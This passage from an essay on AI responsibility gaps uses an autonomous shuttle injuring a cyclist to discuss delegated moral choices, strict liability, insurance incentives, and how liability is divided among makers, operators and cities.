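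There is also a case for leaving some gaps open. John Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that delegating a terrible choice to a machine can spare people the moral burden of making it. Ryan and colleagues summarise a related argument by Munch that a gap can protect individuals from unfair blame, and that handing decisions to AI can relieve people of making them.

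Such relief could be valuable to a supervisor who would otherwise have to choose between two injured people. But the choice then moves to the maker and the city, who decide in advance how hard a shuttle may brake when braking protects a cyclist but endangers standing passengers. They have more time than the supervisor to make that choice, and more reason to explain it.

Ryan and colleagues oppose leaving responsibility unclear because they want to protect people from unfair blame and learn from accidents. Danaher's own earlier work on the "retribution gap" supports their concern, since people who want to punish someone but find no suitable target may look for a scapegoat. The city can keep the good part of Munch's argument by excusing those who took proper care while still requiring them to explain what they did. This leaves a culpability gap but no accountability gap, provided the forum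 can impose consequences for a poor explanation.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes shared responsibility as a solution in medicine. The shuttle companies could share responsibility too, but each would need to answer for specific decisions of its own, because sharing would otherwise recreate the problem of many hands.

### Compensation without fault

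If the main concern is the victim, the law can make a company pay regardless of who was to blame (strict liability), as it does in the shuttle example. Insurance can spread the cost. This helps the cyclist greatly and removes one reason to look for a scapegoat.

How well it prevents the next injury depends on who pays and how. Suppose that poor recognition at dusk causes four injuries a year, that each costs €40,000 in compensation, and that repairing the software costs €100,000. The compensation comes to

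4 × €40,000 = €160,000

a year, so a company paying it directly would recover the cost of the repair in seven and a half months. If an insurer pays and charges the same premium regardless of the company's record, the repair saves the company nothing. The maker also has little reason to repair the software if only the operating company pays.

Cockburn suggests that insurers could base their prices on how well a company governs its systems. A premium that fell by €160,000 after the repair would restore the incentive. Strict liability reduces the victim's need for evidence, but the insurer would still need the test results and logs to know that the fault existed and that the repair had worked.

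Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that liability rules do not punish risky conduct that causes no provable harm, so the maker could ignore three weeks of near misses without paying anything. They add that rich companies may treat compensation as an affordable cost. A legislator could address the second problem by raising compensation, but the first requires inspections, or professionals who take their duties seriously.

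When several parties share liability, the rule for dividing it can affect how much the victim gets. Suppose a cyclist loses €100,000 and a court finds her 10% at fault, a bankrupt software supplier 60% and the operating company 30%. If each party owes only its own share, she can collect €30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €90,000 from the operating company, which can try to recover the supplier's €60,000 share.

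Nguyen and colleagues favour such a rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, partly to protect victims from the shift of blame seen in their experiment. Telling mock jurors about the financial effect of the tested rules rarely changed how the jurors divided fault. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides responsibility among developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases, which requires evidence of each party's contribution.

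Payment can also leave the question of fault untested, as Uber's settlement after the Tempe crash did. The shuttle contract should therefore require the operating company to pay undisputed medical costs promptly without admitting fault, and require both companies to keep answering the city's questions after the cyclist is paid.
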